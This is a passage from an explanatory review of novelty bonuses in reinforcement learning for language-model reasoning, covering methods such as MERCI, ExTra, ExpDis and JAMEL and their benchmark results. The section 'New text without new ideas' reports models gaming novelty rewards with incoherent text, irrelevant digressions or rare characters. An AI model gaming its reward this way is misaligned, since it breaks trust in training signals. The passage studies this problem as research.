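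Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO averaged 40.5% on single attempts across six mathematics benchmarks, and adding MERCI raised the average to 42.2%. Adding MERCI to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised the average from 42.2% to 44.9%. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts rose from 50% with GRPO to 60% with MERCI, a difference of three problems.

The bonus recovered little of the lost variety in a test on writing database queries. On a benchmark outside the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@16 of 94.6% before training, 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% after GRPO with MERCI. But the accuracy of the model's single best guess rose from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO, and to 78.0% with MERCI added.

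### Rewarding unusual solutions only when they are correct

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, give a bonus only to correct solutions, and judge how unusual they are with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For each solution, they take the 100 tokens that surprised the frozen model most and average the surprise:

$$s = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t\in \mathrm{top}\,100} -\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

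A solution can run to 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the average over all tokens would hardly differ between solutions. The bonus is 0.1 times the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the average for correct solutions to the same problem, limited to between −2 and 2. This is a measure of surprise rather than a count. Because the frozen model doesn't learn, a solution can keep a high score no matter how often the current model repeats it.

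The team trained OLMo3-7B only on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard olympiad problems. The model first learned from another model's puzzle solutions, which raised its pass@32 from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 29% without the bonus and 36% with it. Pass@1 was nearly the same, at 2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it. Results on the puzzles themselves were mixed, and on one type the model solved 79.5% without the bonus and 46% with it.

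The seven-point gain on the olympiad problems is also uncertain. Both models solved the same 20 problems, the bonus model alone solved another 16, and the other model alone solved nine. If neither model were better, a split at least this favourable to the bonus model would occur about 11% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the bonus model's checkpoint based on its mathematics results.

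They attribute the gain to the model's tendency to change course. Ordinary training reduced hypothesis testing by 70% and backtracking by 80%, and the bonus restored much of this behaviour. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, the characteristic recovery patterns appeared in three of 24 successful attempts and eight of 488 failed ones. The patterns were more common in successful attempts, but 21 of the 24 successes did not show them.

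*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares whole lines of reasoning instead. A separate model turns each solution into a vector, and a correct solution earns a bonus of one minus its greatest similarity to any earlier solution or any other in its group. This bonus is added after GRPO calculates the advantages. In a group of six correct solutions, if three had bonuses of 0.01 and three had 0.02, adding the bonuses to the rewards first would produce advantages of −1 and 1, as if half of the solutions were wrong. On six mathematics benchmarks, the novelty bonus raised the average pass@16 of Qwen3-1.7B from 66.4% to 70.6%.

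Models can also be trained for pass@k without measuring novelty. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) note in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that count bonuses require careful tuning against the task reward. Their method starts by crediting a solution for the amount it adds to the best result in a random set of K. With eight solutions and K = 4, a correct solution gets a credit of 1 if it is the only correct one, 0.57 if there are two, and 0.03 if there are five. This rewards rare success, but it gives no credit to a second method for solving a problem the model already solves reliably. Like the bonuses for correct solutions, it does not help until the model has found a correct solution.

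### One model to explore and another to keep

The methods above train a single model on both correctness and novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, separate the two, as Whitney and colleagues did for robots. In their method, ExpDis, an *explorer* earns an RND bonus for correct solutions:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} + r_{\text{length}}$$

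The first term is 1 or −1, and the last is a penalty for very long solutions. RND takes the explorer's hidden states as input. ExpDis then discards solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in all. A separate *student* learns to imitate these and then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

The main comparison gave every method 300 training updates, apart from one longer DAPO run. ExpDis used 200 for the explorer and 100 for the student. These are average results for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks:

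| Method | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| ExpDis, several rounds and explorers | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly also made the model worse than the base model on tests of general knowledge and other abilities. The declines were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum expect larger ones in longer training. They point out that a reward for correct mathematics can't detect this kind of damage.

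Several of the methods above improved on GRPO with a direct bonus, so direct bonuses don't always fail. The direct version here adds RND's bonus to the reward before the algorithm compares solutions, which is the order that Hu and colleagues warn against. In the reported ablations, ExpDis beats DAPO only with both the filtering and the student's own reinforcement learning. The tabulated results don't include an explorer without a bonus, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from imitating short, correct solutions.

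Very large bonus weights changed the explorer far more than the student. The table shows the average number of different final answers per problem on AIME 2024:

| Bonus weight λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

The base model gave 8.9 different answers. At λ = 2, the explorer gave more than twice as many, but its accuracy fell, and the student's answers were less varied than the base model's. Student accuracy was highest at about λ = 0.5. Punjwani and Goldblum report that the student remained more accurate than the base model even with very large weights, but they also write that large weights harm the student. Separating the student from the explorer seems to protect it from the explorer's worst behavior without making extreme exploration useful.

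### New text without new ideas

Incoherent text can earn a high novelty score because it is unlike almost everything a competent model writes. When Tuyls and colleagues sampled tokens much more randomly, selecting the most novel solutions no longer helped, probably because incoherent solutions looked new. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable if wrong solutions could earn the bonus, because the model could increase its reward with "novel garbage". MERCI has a filter for meaningless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters that the model writes only to raise its bonus.

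Requiring a correct answer removes most of this incentive, but a correct solution can still contain irrelevant text. The frozen-model score depends on only 100 tokens, so a short, strange digression in an otherwise ordinary solution could in principle raise it.

A model can also change its wording without changing the idea. In ExpDis's tests, adding the bonus directly to DAPO increased the share of distinct short phrases from 0.308 to 0.342, while accuracy fell slightly. Over successive rounds of the full method, the student's phrasing became less varied as its accuracy rose. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore also used a classifier trained to judge whether two solutions take the same approach. By this measure, there were 0.096 different approaches per solution with DAPO and 0.143 with the full method. This is better evidence of new ideas than phrase counts, but it depends on the classifier's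 accuracy.

The same doubt applies to pseudo-counts. MERCI gave its highest bonuses to new reasoning steps, but also to Python code and specialized mathematical terms. Estimated counts of ideas can't be checked against true counts, as estimated visits in a grid world can, until someone decides which texts express the same idea.

### Code that has never run before

Software gives an agent a more exact measure of novelty. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) train an agent called JAMEL to explore web applications. A program records which parts of an application's code have run, and the agent's reward for step t is

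$$r_t = \mathbf{1}\{C(t) > C(t-1)\}$$

where C is the total number of lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once. If opening a menu runs twelve new lines, the agent gets a reward of 1. Opening it again gives nothing unless it triggers other new code. The record survives when the agent returns to the start page, so this is a form of lifelong novelty that drops to zero after one visit. Once the agent has used up the easy actions, only longer sequences earn a reward, which creates a curriculum without a teacher.

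So far, JAMEL has been trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model explored 86 applications. Tian and colleagues kept each episode up to its last rewarded step and trained JAMEL to imitate the resulting 24,000 steps, using a memory that compresses each past step into one vector. On ten new applications, JAMEL ran new code in an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given its full history and screenshots, averaged 20.9 but used about 22 times as many input tokens. Two smaller open agents scored 8.4 and 5.9, though their developers built them to carry out tasks rather than to explore.

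The count is exact for the code that runs but only approximate for the program's behaviour. Producing an error message can run new code without revealing anything useful, while ordering one item and ordering a thousand may run the same lines.

### Choosing problems by rarity

These methods all use novelty to reward or select the model's outputs, but none uses it to choose which problems the model practises, which would be the closest equivalent of low-density goal selection. ExpDis draws its training problems at random. DAPO selects problems by difficulty, and according to Hu and colleagues it discards those whose success rate falls outside a target range, including hard ones the model could learn most from. ExTra keeps the hard problems and has the model continue from a promising partial solution, much as Go-Explore returns to a saved state, but it picks the partial solution the model was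 most certain about while writing rather than the rarest one.

If the model attempts every problem equally often, choosing by rarity and choosing by difficulty give the same result, because the problem it has solved least often, among those it has solved at all, also has the lowest success rate. The two differ only if the method counts something broader, such as problem types or solution methods. For example, a model might solve every geometry problem it sees but have seen only three. Choosing by difficulty would skip geometry as too easy, while choosing by rarity would select more of it.
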